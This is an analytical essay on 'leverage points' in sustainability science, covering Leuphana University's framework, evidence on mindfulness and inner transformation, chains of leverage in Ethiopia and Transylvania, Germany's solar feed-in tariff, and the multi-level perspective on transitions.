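Much of this work came from one project, Leuphana University's *Leverage Points for Sustainability Transformation*, which officially ran from April 2015 to March 2021 with funding from the Volkswagen Foundation and the state of Lower Saxony. About twenty researchers studied food and energy systems, with local cases in Romania's Transylvania region and Lower Saxony's Oldenburg district. The university's *Transdisciplinary case studies* describes plans for scientists to work on social problems with people from administration, business and the arts.

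Transylvania suited the group's argument because Fischer and colleagues had already found that traditional farming there became harder to sustain after Romania joined the EU in 2007. Smallholders struggled to get EU subsidies, partly because their plots were small, and came under pressure to farm more intensively or leave. Researchers in southern Transylvania later proposed working towards a future that people wanted by building on initiatives residents had already begun.

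More than 500 researchers and practitioners attended the project's conference in Lüneburg in February 2019. The special issue that followed two years later contained thirteen papers and ended with nine questions for anyone using the framework:

1. What is the system, and what are its paradigm, design, processes and materials?
2. Which norms and ideas of the problem lie behind that description?
3. Which larger or neighbouring systems is it connected to?
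4. Which properties does the intervention target, and in which system?
5. Which other properties does it affect, including later, elsewhere or indirectly?
6. How does it work in connected systems?
7. Where am I in the system?
8. What are its boundary objects?
9. How do I act, and which norms do I bring?

The editors also wanted users to ask whose system counts and whose sustainability they are trying to create. In south-western Ethiopia, for example, protected forest supports wildlife and provides coffee and honey, but some residents have trouble getting access to it and lose crops to its animals. A conservation agency that defines its system as the forest may consider strict protection a success even if it leaves a neighbouring farmer worse off. Users can describe both the agency's system and the farmer's with the four characteristics, but can't use them to choose between the two.

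### What the regrouping gains and loses

Four categories are easier to remember than twelve, and researchers are more likely to agree that something is a rule than to agree on its exact rank. The regrouping also avoids arguments about the middle of the list, where Meadows seems to have been least certain.

The shorter list loses some of Meadows's most practical distinctions. She recommended slowing a reinforcing loop before strengthening the balancing loop that restrains it, but the shorter list classes both as feedbacks. It also classes both a public register of factory emissions and a new constitution as design, although the register is much easier to introduce. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* quotes Abson and colleagues as describing parameters as "modifiable" and "mechanistic". Those words fit a tax rate better than Hungary's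 road network, though both count as parameters. People who build models may need the full list. *Places to intervene in a model* proposes using all twelve places to classify how a model changes as stakeholders contribute to it.

In the group's latest restatement, *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential*, Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025) keep the four characteristics but assume that a system typically has several intents, designs, feedbacks and parameters, which can conflict. In their Ethiopian case, the national government pursues cash income and productivity, while local communities value shared and secure livelihoods. The national goal dominates because the government has more power.

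This is more realistic than a single goal at the top of a hierarchy, but it weakens the argument from depth. Riechers and colleagues also write that changing design and intent "automatically" affects feedbacks and parameters, but a new goal among Ethiopian villagers might affect very little if the government can override it. A reformer would therefore need to know how deep a goal lies, who holds it and what power they have. In 2025 the group judged that concrete approaches to finding leverage points, and to acting on them, were "still widely lacking".

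## The case for changing worldviews and inner lives first

A goal or a paradigm exists only because people hold it. Some sustainability researchers therefore conclude that the deepest leverage lies inside people and that reformers should start there. Their approach, which they call inner transformation, aims to change systems by changing the values, beliefs, emotions and worldviews of the people in them. Meadows gave them some encouragement, because she thought one person's paradigm could change quickly, unlike a whole society's.

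### What sustainability science leaves out

In *Inside-out sustainability*, Ives, Freeth and Fischer (2019) argue that sustainability researchers have studied ecosystems, markets and governments in detail but have almost entirely neglected people's inner lives. They consider inner lives a deep leverage point in the Leuphana group's sense.

Following the American writer Ken Wilber, they sort knowledge into four realms, and they use permafrost to show how the questions differ. Questions about things ("it") include how much carbon the frozen ground holds. Questions about systems ("they") include which feedbacks follow when permafrost melts. Questions about what people share ("we") include how to address climate change in a "post-truth" culture. The neglected realm ("I") covers what motivates a particular person to act on climate change and to keep acting.

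Ives and colleagues argue for studying people's inner lives because motives drive behaviour, and sustainability requires people to behave differently. Reflection can show people where their values differ from those of their society, and help them see things from the perspective of an animal or someone far away. The researchers picture a system as an iceberg, with visible events at the top and "mental models", a term foundations have also adopted, at the bottom. They concede that inner change alone is unlikely to be enough, and want it studied together with institutions and politics.

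They also value a healthy inner life as an end in itself, so they object that tax incentives for electric cars implicitly appeal to greed and materialism. But an electric car bought out of greed emits no more than one bought out of concern for the climate, so the objection doesn't show that the incentive has little leverage. Evidence that buyers went back to petrol once the incentive ended, or that the incentive weakened their other motives, would show this. Researchers could measure both.

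### Which inner changes are deep

In *Inner transformation to sustainability as a deep leverage point*, Woiwode, Schäpke and colleagues (2021) combined a literature review with notes from four workshops they hosted at conferences between 2016 and 2019. Each workshop had 20 to 40 participants, who were researchers and practitioners mainly from Europe. They grouped what participants said into eight elements that connect inner change to sustainability, such as self-awareness, compassion and a sense of connection to nature. They then placed examples at the Leuphana group's four depths.

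| Depth | Examples in individuals | Examples in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Consumer choices | Shared consumption habits, social activism |
| Feedbacks | Well-being, breaking routines | Resolving conflicts |
| Design | Ability to experiment and to think in systems | Innovation, learning to question rules |
| Intent | Values, connection to nature | Awareness of shared paradigms |

The table shows that something inner can still be a shallow leverage point. Woiwode and colleagues put attitudes to consumption near the shallow end, although a shopper's attitude to packaging is as much inside the head as a worldview is. It is harder to see why they also put activism there, since campaigners often want to change laws, which count as design. The team calls the sorting tentative. Workshops on inner transformation also attract people who already believe in it, so participants' agreement is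 weak evidence that it works.

The practical examples are more informative. The TRANSIT research project studied more than 100 local initiatives and 20 global networks. About a third of the initiatives it analysed had gone through internal crises, for instance over leadership, money or values, and self-reflection and emotional learning helped them cope. Residents of ecovillages, where people try to live sustainably together, sit in circles and listen to one another. The Transition Movement, which has more than 1,000 local initiatives, set up "Heart and Soul" groups early on to explore the psychology of change.

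These examples support a more modest claim than the one about worldviews. Inner work may help a group survive its quarrels and so get more done. A resident of the Scottish ecovillage Findhorn said that many visitors leave "completely transformed", but that impression doesn't show how they live a year later.

A more radical version of the argument is that the Leuphana programme doesn't go deep enough, because "intent" is too broad a target, grouping ordinary goals with paradigms and the power to transcend them. On this view, unsustainability has a single root cause, which is that people see themselves as separate from nature and in charge of it. Improving what people already do, or even choosing better things to do, therefore can't replace changing how they see the world. The proposed remedy is a new core metaphor for humanity's place in the world, and the main evidence for it is biomimicry,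 in which designers copy nature's solutions.

But designers can copy nature without changing their worldview, and their customers don't have to change theirs either. A single root cause also explains too little. In Meadows's overfishing example, a captain who reveres the sea still has a reason to catch the last fish before a rival does.

### From practice to behaviour

For inner transformation to change a system, a practice or experience has to change people's values, the new values have to change their behaviour, and that behaviour has to change institutions. Researchers have tested the first two steps mostly with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay attention to the present moment without judging it.

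*The effect of online mindfulness training on connectedness to oneself, to others* (2026) describes a model in which meditation may affect environmental behaviour directly. Meditation may also affect it by improving mental health or through qualities such as compassion and connection to nature.

An effect that passes through several steps can shrink at each one. Suppose a course raises people's sense of connection to nature by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ), and each standard deviation of connection raises green behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations. The course then raises green behaviour by only 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference that small.

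Early hopes for mindfulness rested on surveys. *Mindful Climate Action* (2016) describes a survey of 100 people in which those who acted with more awareness also reported more sustainable behaviour, and another of 821 people that linked mindfulness, ecological behaviour and well-being. *Practice Matters* (Thiermann, Sheate and Vercammen, 2020) compared 300 people and found that their environmental motives and consumption of animal protein varied with their meditation experience. These studies don't show whether meditation changed people or whether people who already cared about the environment were more likely to meditate.

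Mindfulness may make people's behaviour greener by leading them to take better care of their health, rather than through their environmental values. The data in *Mindfully Green and Healthy* (2018) fit this indirect path. For example, someone who starts cycling to work to get fit burns less petrol, even without thinking about the climate.

Simon Goldberg led a more direct test, which the Center for Healthy Minds' *Study finds mindfulness training may not be enough to increase eco-friendliness* describes as the first randomised trial of its kind. The trial assigned 125 people to an eight-week mindfulness-based stress reduction course, a similarly structured comparison course or a waiting list. The mindfulness course did not improve environmental attitudes or behaviour significantly more than either alternative. If the three groups were about the same size, the trial could reliably detect only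 differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it is evidence against a large effect but could have missed a small one.

The same researchers compared 31 long-term meditators, who had practised for an average of 9,154 hours, with people who had never meditated. The meditators scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on environmental attitudes, which puts the average meditator above about 74% of non-meditators, but their environmental behaviour was not significantly different. This well-known gap between what people say they value and what they do matters for any theory that treats values as a leverage point.

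Other trials have mostly disappointed too:

- A mindfulness course adapted to sustainability made students and employees more mindful but did not change their consumption or their attitudes to it.
- A course in mindfulness and stress reduction improved attitudes to vegetarian food, but the same researchers could not replicate the result.
- *Nature Enhanced Meditation* reports a trial in which 97 people meditated online for four weeks, to either nature sounds or spa-like sounds. Mindfulness, connection to nature and environmental behaviour all rose. But both groups meditated, so the trial can't separate the effect of meditating from that of taking part in a study. Nature sounds made a difference only to how fast people's connection to nature grew.

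The most awkward result comes from a study in which choices had real consequences. In *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes*, people new to mindfulness chose between cutting carbon emissions and receiving a cash bonus, and decided how much to donate to environmental organisations. They did this before and after either mindfulness training or a control course. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that mindfulness would make people greener, but it made them less green.

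One participant in Woiwode's workshop pointed out that Google also runs such trainings, and that people can use meditation to become personally stronger and richer. Another replied that meditation lets people experience themselves as part of a larger whole, so they will come to reflect on sustainability anyway. The trials so far support the first participant's view. The 2026 paper reviews earlier experiments and calls them "not particularly promising".

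Proponents have two reasonable replies. One is that greener behaviour may take a year or more to develop, so trials lasting weeks would miss it. That is possible, but the long-term meditators had practised for thousands of hours and still did not behave measurably differently. The other is that inner transformation is much broader than mindfulness and includes education, religious practice and living in a community. But a broader approach needs its own evidence, and Woiwode and colleagues accept that research on what works is "still in its infancy". They also find it hard to connect inner change to behaviour.

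### Whether changed people change institutions

Even strong evidence that meditation makes people greener would not show that greener people change the wider system. Critics call the focus on inner life an "Inward Turn" and argue that it wrongly assumes that environmental problems are the sum of billions of individual choices and that people make those choices freely. They think lasting relations between people, such as money, taxes and social pressure, shape much of what individuals do, so different people in the same positions would behave in much the same way.

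Suppose 10,000 people commute to a town whose last bus leaves at six. If all of them came to care more about the climate, those who worked until seven would still drive home. But if 200 of them organised and persuaded the council to run a later bus, everyone could use it, including people whose values had never changed. In this example, what a few people did together matters more than how many changed inwardly.

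The critics want researchers to identify the structures behind a particular problem, work out how to change them, and ask which organisations could do it. Emotion and empathy still matter in this approach, because people's inner lives affect who joins a movement and whether they stay. The critics also accept that changing minds works where little else stands in the way, as when people learn to sort their recycling. But advice to cut personal carbon footprints offers little guidance to people on a coast facing rising seas.

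The objection is strong against anyone who expects private virtue alone to change society, but weaker against the researchers it targets, who explicitly deny that inner change is enough. The critics also worry that a focus on inner life will divert researchers from studying and helping collective movements. That could happen, but they give no evidence that people who meditate or examine their values organise any less. The experience of the Transition Movement suggests that some activists do both.

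Christine Wamsler, a sustainability researcher at Lund University and a co-author of Woiwode's paper, has developed the fullest version of the reply. Her 2021 systematic review with colleagues, *Linking internal and external transformation for sustainability and climate action*, proposes an integrated model of inner and outer change. According to LUCSUS, Lund's centre for sustainability studies, the inner qualities that matter in the model are awareness, connection, insight, purpose and agency. Two years later, in an account of a follow-up article, LUCSUS quoted Wamsler as saying that individual, collective and system change are "entangled".

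In practice, this means working at all three levels. Individuals might take a course, groups might set up places to talk and experiment, and governments might judge their own performance partly by compassion or kindness. Ecuador's 2008 constitution recognises the legal rights of nature, identified with the earth goddess Pachamama. This made an Indigenous worldview part of the law without first changing every Ecuadorian's mind.

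This reply answers the charge of individualism, but if inner and outer change depend on each other, there is no general reason to begin with inner change. A reformer might do better to start with an outer change, such as a new bus timetable. Wamsler's own review also gives the critics some support. According to IIIEE, another Lund institute, the review found that "simplistic, one-way perspectives" dominate the research on how inner and outer change are connected.

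The link to institutions is the least tested part of the argument. Wamsler and Osberg attribute the failure to turn climate goals into policy partly to approaches that neglect people's inner lives. Small budgets or opposition from industry could produce the same failure, and telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar governments. Wamsler and her co-authors want training for climate leaders to teach participants to challenge unsustainable paradigms and bring inner development into the institutions where they work. Participants' reports of feeling more able to do this would not show that their institutions had changed.

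Lang and Wiek (2021), in *Structuring and advancing solution-oriented research for sustainability*, treat changing values as a possible deep lever that still needs experiments and later evaluation. Researchers could randomly select half of a large group of city planning departments, train their staff, and compare the budgets and rules that the trained and untrained departments adopt over the next few years. This would test Wamsler's claim about institutions, which studies of individual shoppers or meditators cannot do.

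## The case for linking shallow changes to deep ones

Some researchers conclude that changes at a single depth are not enough. A new tax rate may achieve little if the rules around it stay the same, as may a new worldview if people have no practical way to act on it. They think reformers should connect changes at several depths so that each makes the next one easier, which makes the order of the changes matter as much as their depth.

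Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations*. They surveyed 129 local projects in a German and a French biosphere reserve, regions that UNESCO designates as models of sustainable development. They argue that projects aimed only at deep points, such as guided walks meant to change people's relationship with nature, had limited potential because they lacked concrete action. The group of projects they rated most transformative targeted both shallow and deep points. One project in that group aimed to reorganise bus timetables near Berlin and to get towns, transport firms and tourism organisations to plan travel together.

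The result is weaker than it sounds because Dabard and colleagues measured potential by the depth of the outcomes that project representatives reported and by their efforts to spread them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a project changed its region. The percentages for the top group also suggest that it contained only six projects, and the summary table lists that group under deep leverage alone, although the text says it worked at both depths.

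### How a chain is built

Riechers and colleagues define a chain of leverage as elements at different depths, and at levels of government from local to global, reinforcing one another. A deep-to-shallow chain might start when a city council decides that streets exist mainly for the people who live on them. Planners then rewrite the rules for street design, and engineers narrow the lanes and lower the speed limits. A shallow-to-deep chain might start when the council closes one street to cars for a summer. Residents like it, people on other streets demand the same, and the public starts to question what streets are for.

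The framework has four steps. Analysts first list the system's important elements at each of the four depths. They then judge which elements dominate, which are suppressed and which disrupt the rest. Next, they look for links that join elements into chains. Finally, they choose where to intervene. They can add a missing element or link, strengthen a weak chain, weaken a dominant one, or reduce a disruption.

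Residents of the city might already want quieter streets and put out planters to slow traffic, but have no legal way to request a closure. The missing link in the chain is then a rule, which a simple application procedure would supply. Another city might have the procedure but no residents who want to use it. Under the framework, the depth at which to intervene therefore depends on which link is missing.

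### Two chains in Jimma

The main case is Jimma, a zone of south-western Ethiopia with about 3 million people, nearly 90% of them rural. The government and local farmers both want food security, but they pursue it through different chains, which the table shows in simplified form.

| Depth | Government's chain | Farmers' chain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Higher output and more crops for sale | Trust and secure, shared livelihoods |
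| Design | Farm advisers and official household groups | Customs for sharing work and decisions |
| Feedbacks | Advisers monitor farmers' progress | Shared work builds trust, which encourages more sharing |
| Parameters | More fertiliser, herbicide and improved seed | Timelier sowing, fewer crops lost to wildlife |

The farmers' chain depends on three customs. In Dado, farmers take turns working on one another's land. In Dabo, people help a neighbour without expecting the same labour in return. In Diddaro, farmers with adjoining fields agree on what to plant and guard the crops together.

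The chains conflict at several depths. Herbicides reduce the need for weeding, which gives farmers less reason to join Dado or Dabo. The official groups are compulsory and organised by where people live, whereas Diddaro brings together farmers with adjoining fields. Some farmers also said the official groups served political purposes, such as getting neighbours to spy on one another. A change meant to raise yields can therefore weaken the trust that another chain depends on.

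Riechers and colleagues suggest strengthening the farmers' customs, extending them to national policy, and dismantling or rebuilding the government's institutions. They drew the links and judged their strength from long experience of the region, without collecting new data. A 2018 survey of 150 households there only partly fits their account of a slowly eroding local chain. About a third of those who answered thought Dado and Dabo had declined over ten years, but 46% thought Diddaro had grown.

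The survey is also a reason to be careful about dismantling anything. Just over half the households said their food security had improved in the past decade, while about a third said it had worsened. Those who saw an improvement credited advisers, improved seed and fertiliser, as well as local cooperation. Weakening the government's chain could leave some of them with less food.

### Finding the missing links in Transylvania

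The first principle in *Three principles for co-designing sustainability intervention strategies* (Lam, Horcea-Milcu and colleagues, 2019) is to find existing and planned local initiatives that move a place towards a future its people want. The second is to design a strategy that strengthens those initiatives and fills the gaps between them. The third is to identify what drives change, what blocks it and where leverage might lie.

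They applied the principles in Southern Transylvania, where local people and researchers had developed four scenarios for 2050. The favourite scenario, "Balance Brings Beauty", combined prosperity with traditional landscapes and small-scale farming. In 2016, the team interviewed ten non-governmental organisations and held a workshop where 27 people from 18 organisations also described an intermediate state for 2030. The researchers divided the vision into 35 elements and counted the initiatives working on each.

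Fifteen initiatives were strengthening communities and ten were encouraging people to get involved. But the team found none working on 13 of the elements, including poverty, infrastructure and the profitability of small farms. Most of these gaps were economic or material, yet the leverage points workshop participants named were often deep, such as worldviews and political structures. A young farmer who shares the vision may still leave if the farm can't support a family.

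The count isn't fully reliable, because it includes no initiative on small-scale food processing even though one of the ten organisations was promoting community-owned processing units. That project illustrates amplification, the strategy the team proposed. Steady funding could keep a unit going, other villages could copy it, and its members could press for food rules that suit small producers. Pressing for those rules would link a modest local project to a change in design.

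Organisations in the region worked together more between 2016 and 2019 than they had a few years earlier. This fits the strategy, but Lam and colleagues did not monitor its effect on society, and the organisations might have worked together more anyway.

### Policies and norms that change each other

Chapin, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Earth stewardship*, focus on the link between incentives and social norms (shared expectations about how people should behave). They argue that either can change first and lead the other to change, but that both must change in the end. In one model they cite, the carbon tax needed to change people's behaviour is about 40% lower if green preferences spread through social networks, so a tax of €100 a tonne could fall to €60.

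In England, a charge for plastic bags came before a change in attitudes. From October 2015, large shops had to charge 5p for a bag. Bag use fell within a month across age, gender and income groups, and support for other charges on plastic waste rose. In south-western Ethiopia, new formal rules on gender brought more women into public activities, and people's views of what women could do gradually changed.

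Britain's abolition of slavery began with a change in norms. In 1787, twelve religious campaigners began arguing that slavery was morally unacceptable, and boycotts and public education spread the idea. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Incentives also changed, as European farmers began producing sugar from beet and the government compensated slave owners. Chapin and colleagues doubt that any single strategy would have succeeded. They may be right, but we can't tell from one country's history which changes were necessary.

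A norm and a policy can also serve the same purpose. Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 2 to each country. If both cut, each gains 1. But a country gains 2 if only the other cuts, so neither does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a country loses 2 if it free-rides on the other's cut, either through trade penalties or because its people feel ashamed. Free-riding then gains it nothing, so each country does better by cutting if it expects the other to cut. A country that cuts alone still loses 1, so the two have to coordinate. Chapin and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a case where the threat of trade restrictions helped countries cooperate.

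### Germany's guaranteed price for solar power

Complex policies often have to start with whatever meets the least resistance. According to Chapin and colleagues, Germany and California first used incentives to lower the cost of cutting emissions, then addressed fairness, the design of institutions and free-riding. Germany's feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar power, shows how much a change in one number can lead to.

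From 1991, German utilities had to buy renewable electricity at a set share of the retail price. For solar power, the price was about 8.5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, far below the cost of producing it. At the end of 1999, Germany had less than 0.1 gigawatts of solar panels. Wind power, which was much cheaper to produce, had grown to more than 4 gigawatts under the same law.

In April 2000, a new law raised the price for solar power to 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and guaranteed it for twenty years. A household whose panels produced 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year could count on about €1,500 annually. The duty to buy renewable power already existed, so the main change for solar was the higher price, which roughly covered the cost of a rooftop system for owners who also got a cheap government loan. This is an example of Meadows's caveat about parameters, because the higher price started a reinforcing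 loop that the lower one had not.

As people bought solar panels, manufacturers built bigger factories and learned to make panels more cheaply, and lower prices attracted more buyers. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. Between 2000 and 2012, the world's solar capacity grew from a little over 1 gigawatt to about 100, with about a third of it in Germany. That is about six doublings, which would reduce the price to about a quarter of its starting level (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The price actually fell further, from roughly $5 a watt to less than $1, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories.

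The loop also helped change rules elsewhere, as dozens of countries adopted guaranteed prices. Chinese firms had expanded largely by exporting to Europe, and in 2011, as European governments cut their support, China introduced a national guaranteed price. By the end of 2015 it had more solar capacity than Germany. Investors and energy ministries came to expect that solar power could compete with coal and gas. It is less clear that anyone's deeper goals changed, since Chinese officials could have supported solar power just to protect an export industry.

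Within Germany, the boom also set off a balancing loop. The surcharge consumers paid on their electricity to fund renewable power rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to more than 6 in 2014. The government sharply cut the price it guaranteed to new solar plants, and annual installations fell from nearly 8 gigawatts in 2012 to less than 2 in 2014.

This looks like a shallow-to-deep chain only if the story starts in 2000. Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, a few towns had tried higher solar tariffs in the 1990s, and the national law followed the election of a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens in 1998. Someone who started with the anti-nuclear campaigns could describe the tariff as the result of a change in values.

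### What would show that a chain had failed

The most convincing chains here were traced in hindsight. A historian who knows that slavery ended or that solar power became cheap can work backwards and leave out similar efforts that led nowhere. Researchers proposed changes in Jimma and Transylvania in advance, but have not reported whether making those changes led to the later ones in the chain.

The German law is a partial exception, because its drafters expected costs to fall. They scheduled the price for new plants to fall by 5% each year from 2002, which would have brought it to about 29 cents by 2012. By April 2012, the government was offering even small rooftop systems less than 20 cents. The drafters had foreseen the loop but underestimated its strength. They had also planned to close the tariff to new plants soon after total capacity reached 350 megawatts. Parliament later dropped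 that limit, and by the end of 2012 Germany had nearly a hundred times that capacity.

Spain shows that the same first link can lead to a different result. A generous guaranteed price helped bring in more than 2.5 gigawatts of solar power in 2008. The cost alarmed the government, which capped support for new plants, and installations fell to less than a tenth of a gigawatt in 2009. It later cut payments to existing plants too. The boom did not secure lasting support, so the tariff alone was not enough to predict what would follow.

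A chain is testable only if its supporters write down in advance which change should follow which, how large each change should be and when it should happen. The chain fails if the first change happens and the next one doesn't follow in time. In Transylvania, the 2030 state provides a deadline. If local organisations work together more closely but small farms have not become more profitable by then, the link has failed.

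The claim that one change led to another also fails if the second happens just as fast in places that didn't make the first at that time. Wales and Scotland already charged for plastic bags when England began. If support for other plastic charges rose as much there over the same months, England's new charge probably didn't cause the rise in England.

Longer chains are also less likely to work. If each of four links has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 41% chance of working. Chains are therefore better when their early links are useful on their own. Solar panels on German roofs would have produced electricity even if no other country had copied the tariff, whereas a workshop held only to prepare for a later policy change achieves nothing if that change never comes.

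## The view from transition studies: niches, regimes and timing

Germany's first law obliging utilities to buy renewable power passed in 1990 largely because of its timing. Parliament had already defeated several similar proposals, but that year the government was busy with reunification, and nobody expected the law to have much effect. Meadows's list of leverage points would not have helped a campaigner see that 1990 was a good year to try again.

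Timing matters more in transition studies, which examines how societies replace one way of meeting a need with another, usually over decades. Its dominant theory is the multi-level perspective, which the innovation scholar Frank Geels set out in 2002, building on earlier work by Arie Rip and René Kemp.

### Three levels

The theory explains technological transitions by what happens at three levels. Niches are sheltered spaces where people develop new technologies or practices that could not yet survive in an open market. The shelter may be a research grant or a buyer, such as an army, that cares more about performance than cost. The regime is the set of shared rules and habits that guides the firms, engineers, officials and users of an established technology. The landscape consists of outside conditions, such as wars or population growth, that people in the system can't change in the short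 term.

*Configuring sociotechnical policy mixes for transformative change*, a 2019 conference paper by Kanger, Sovacool and Noorkõiv, gives the example of horse-drawn carriages. As cities grew in the 19th century, carriages became too slow. Operators first put them on rails, a fix within the regime. The same pressure also created an opening for bicycles, trams and eventually cars.

Regimes usually survive such pressure. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026), a textbook chapter, describes several kinds of lock-in that protect them. Owners have already paid for their plants, and decades of small improvements have made the old technology cheap and reliable. People have built their routines around it, and regulations often favour established firms, which lobby to keep those rules. A new technology breaks through if it is good enough when outside pressure has weakened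 the regime. If the pressure comes too early, nothing is ready to replace the old system.

### German electricity between two nuclear accidents

Germany's power system illustrates this because it went through a similar shock twice. The 1986 Chernobyl accident turned many Germans against nuclear power, and some farmers and activists put up wind turbines to show there was an alternative. But wind and solar power were expensive and performed poorly, and the government continued to support nuclear energy. Renewables supplied 3.6% of Germany's electricity in 1990. Four years later, Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought they would probably never supply more than 4%.

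By 2009 renewables supplied 15.9% of electricity. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government restored a plan to phase out nuclear power that it had recently overturned. It also set ambitious targets for renewables, which reached 44.6% of electricity in 2022.

The established utilities produced only 6.5% of Germany's renewable electricity in 2010. After the electricity market opened to competition in 1998, they had concentrated on mergers and foreign expansion, and later invested in new coal and gas plants. Then the financial crisis reduced demand, wind and solar power pushed down wholesale prices, and the new plants lost much of their value. In 2014 the utility E.ON split into one company for renewables and grids and another for conventional power.

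This history fits the theory, but we can't tell from two accidents how much the readiness of wind and solar mattered. Germany also had an earlier phase-out plan to return to in 2011, which it didn't have in 1986.

The levels are flexible enough to fit many other histories too. The textbook chapter counts the 1998 election of a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens as a landscape shock. But the landscape is supposed to lie outside the system, and opponents of nuclear power, who built some of the early turbines, could also influence the election by campaigning and voting. If analysts can assign an event to whichever level fits their account, it is hard to see what history would count against the theory. Critics have made a similar complaint about the term "regime", and later researchers responded by distinguishing the rules from the physical system they govern.

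### Six places for policy to act

Kanger, Sovacool and Noorkõiv (2020), in *Six policy intervention points for sustainability transitions*, turned the theory into a list for policymakers. The examples and percentages below come from their 2019 paper. Each percentage is the share of 69 research articles that discussed that point.

| Intervention point | Example | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulate different niches | China funded research on hybrid, fuel-cell and battery cars without picking a winner | 80% |
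| Accelerate the niches | Denmark supported steady improvements to simple wind turbines | 72% |
| Destabilise the regime | Several European countries ended reduced VAT rates on energy | 45% |
| Address the spillovers of destabilisation | Germany paid for retraining and early retirement for Ruhr coal miners | 9% |
| Coordinate several regimes | Freiburg changed its energy, transport and housing together | 0% |
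| Tilt the landscape | Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol | 4% |

The Danish example comes closest to a small cause with a large effect. Denmark spent roughly $100 million on wind energy research between 1976 and 1995, about 4.2% of the $2.4 billion spent worldwide. The US government spent nearly eleven times as much as Denmark, yet by 1985 Danish manufacturers held half the world market.

The percentages measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what governments do. For example, none of the 69 articles discussed coordination between regimes, although Freiburg had been moving towards an "ecological city" since the 1970s. Kanger and colleagues searched only one database and required the phrase "policy mix", so they would have missed a study of retraining miners that didn't use those words. Still, 136 of the 145 mentions they counted concerned the first three points.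 Their 2020 article reached the same broad conclusion, that this research largely neglects the wider context of niches and regimes.

They use Estonia to show why the neglected points matter. Most of its electricity came from oil shale, a rock that power plants burn. The government subsidised renewables and, from 2011 to 2014, electric cars, but it also kept subsidising oil shale. Opponents had blocked reform since the mid-1990s by pointing to energy security, regional unemployment and the risk of unrest. The shale lies near the Russian border, in a region with an ethnic Russian majority that had sought autonomy in the early 1990s. A government that wants to weaken the oil shale regime therefore has to deal with those fears first, for example by offering workers generous early retirement. It also has to clean up its power plants if electric cars are to reduce emissions much.

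The advice is sensible and more specific than a call to change Estonia's energy goals. But Kanger had already studied the oil shale industry, so the example doesn't show that someone new to the country would have found the obstacle by working through the six points.

Tilting the landscape is an odd intervention to propose, because the team defines the landscape as something that people in a system cannot shape in the short or medium term. The team is thinking of joint action. For instance, Germany and Italy got parts of their national bioenergy strategies adopted at EU level, and EU policy then put pressure on both countries.

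The list has since grown to eight points, because Deep Transitions' *What are intervention points?*, from Kanger's research group, divides coordination into creating, consolidating and breaking links between systems. Using renewable power to electrify railways creates a link, and selling investments in fossil fuel companies breaks one. The European Environment Agency has applied the framework to EU food policy and, according to IÖW's *Transforming Europe's food system*, found gaps and inconsistencies that limit how far the policy can transform the food system.

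### Depth or timing

The table compares how the two frameworks would approach German electricity.

| Question | Leverage points | Multi-level perspective |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | The plants, feedback loops, rules and goals that the analyst chooses to include | The technology and the people, rules and habits around it, together with its niches and landscape |
| Who acts? | Often left open | Utilities, farmers with turbines, ministries, parties, churches |
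| What role does time play? | Delays, and how quickly old plants wear out | Phases lasting decades, with openings such as 1990 and 2011 |
| How does resistance appear? | It tends to increase with depth | Utilities lobby, and coalitions form against them |
| What should a reformer do? | Change the rules and goals of electricity supply | Develop alternatives, then push for a phase-out when the regime weakens |

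In both frameworks, rules and beliefs keep a system in place. The regime largely corresponds to what Abson and colleagues call design and intent, so people using either framework would expect a small change in a standard to leave most of the system unchanged.

Meadows's essay and the multi-level perspective treat power differently. In 1997 German utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments for renewable electricity. Environmental groups, metalworkers, farmers and church groups protested, and parliament rejected the proposal. A historian using the multi-level perspective would study how that coalition formed. Meadows's warning that systems resist deep change would help less, because the fight was over a payment rate, and she ranks numbers like that as the weakest leverage points.

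The larger disagreement is about depth. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* points out that the green innovations now spreading fastest are mostly technologies that fit into existing systems, such as solar panels and electric cars. Those that require people to change more, such as car sharing and whole-house renovation, have stayed small. It suggests that instead of "repeating calls for 'deeper' change", researchers could study when a quick technical change forces others. Solar panels, for example, create a need for batteries and smarter grids.

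This is a fair challenge to a reformer who has ten years to cut emissions. But it shows only that deep changes spread slowly, as Meadows would expect. A shallower change, such as replacing every petrol car with an electric one, would still leave the traffic jams.

Advice to wait for the right moment is also hard to follow, because openings are much easier to recognise afterwards. The people who passed the 1990 law did not know they had found one. Reformers can prepare by making the alternative cheaper and having a bill ready, so that they don't need to predict the next shock.

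### How deep a transition has to go

Kiel, Candel and colleagues combined the two frameworks in *Configurations of leverage points for the deliberate acceleration of ideal-type transition pathways* (2025). They worked out which of the four system characteristics must change in each of four pathways that transition researchers had already described.

| Pathway | What happens | What has to change |
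|---|---|---|
| Technological substitution | A finished innovation replaces the old technology | Parameters and feedbacks |
| Transformation | Established firms develop an unfinished innovation | Parameters, feedbacks and design |
| Reconfiguration | Several finished innovations join the old system and gradually alter it | Mainly design, plus parameters and feedbacks |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | The regime breaks up and several innovations compete to replace it | All four, including intent |

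On this view, how deeply a reformer has to intervene depends on the innovation. When governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers already had substitutes and went on making refrigerators and hairspray. Kiel and colleagues class this as the shallowest pathway. Kanger and colleagues use the same treaty as their main example of tilting the landscape, so an intervention can be shallow even if it reaches every country in the world.

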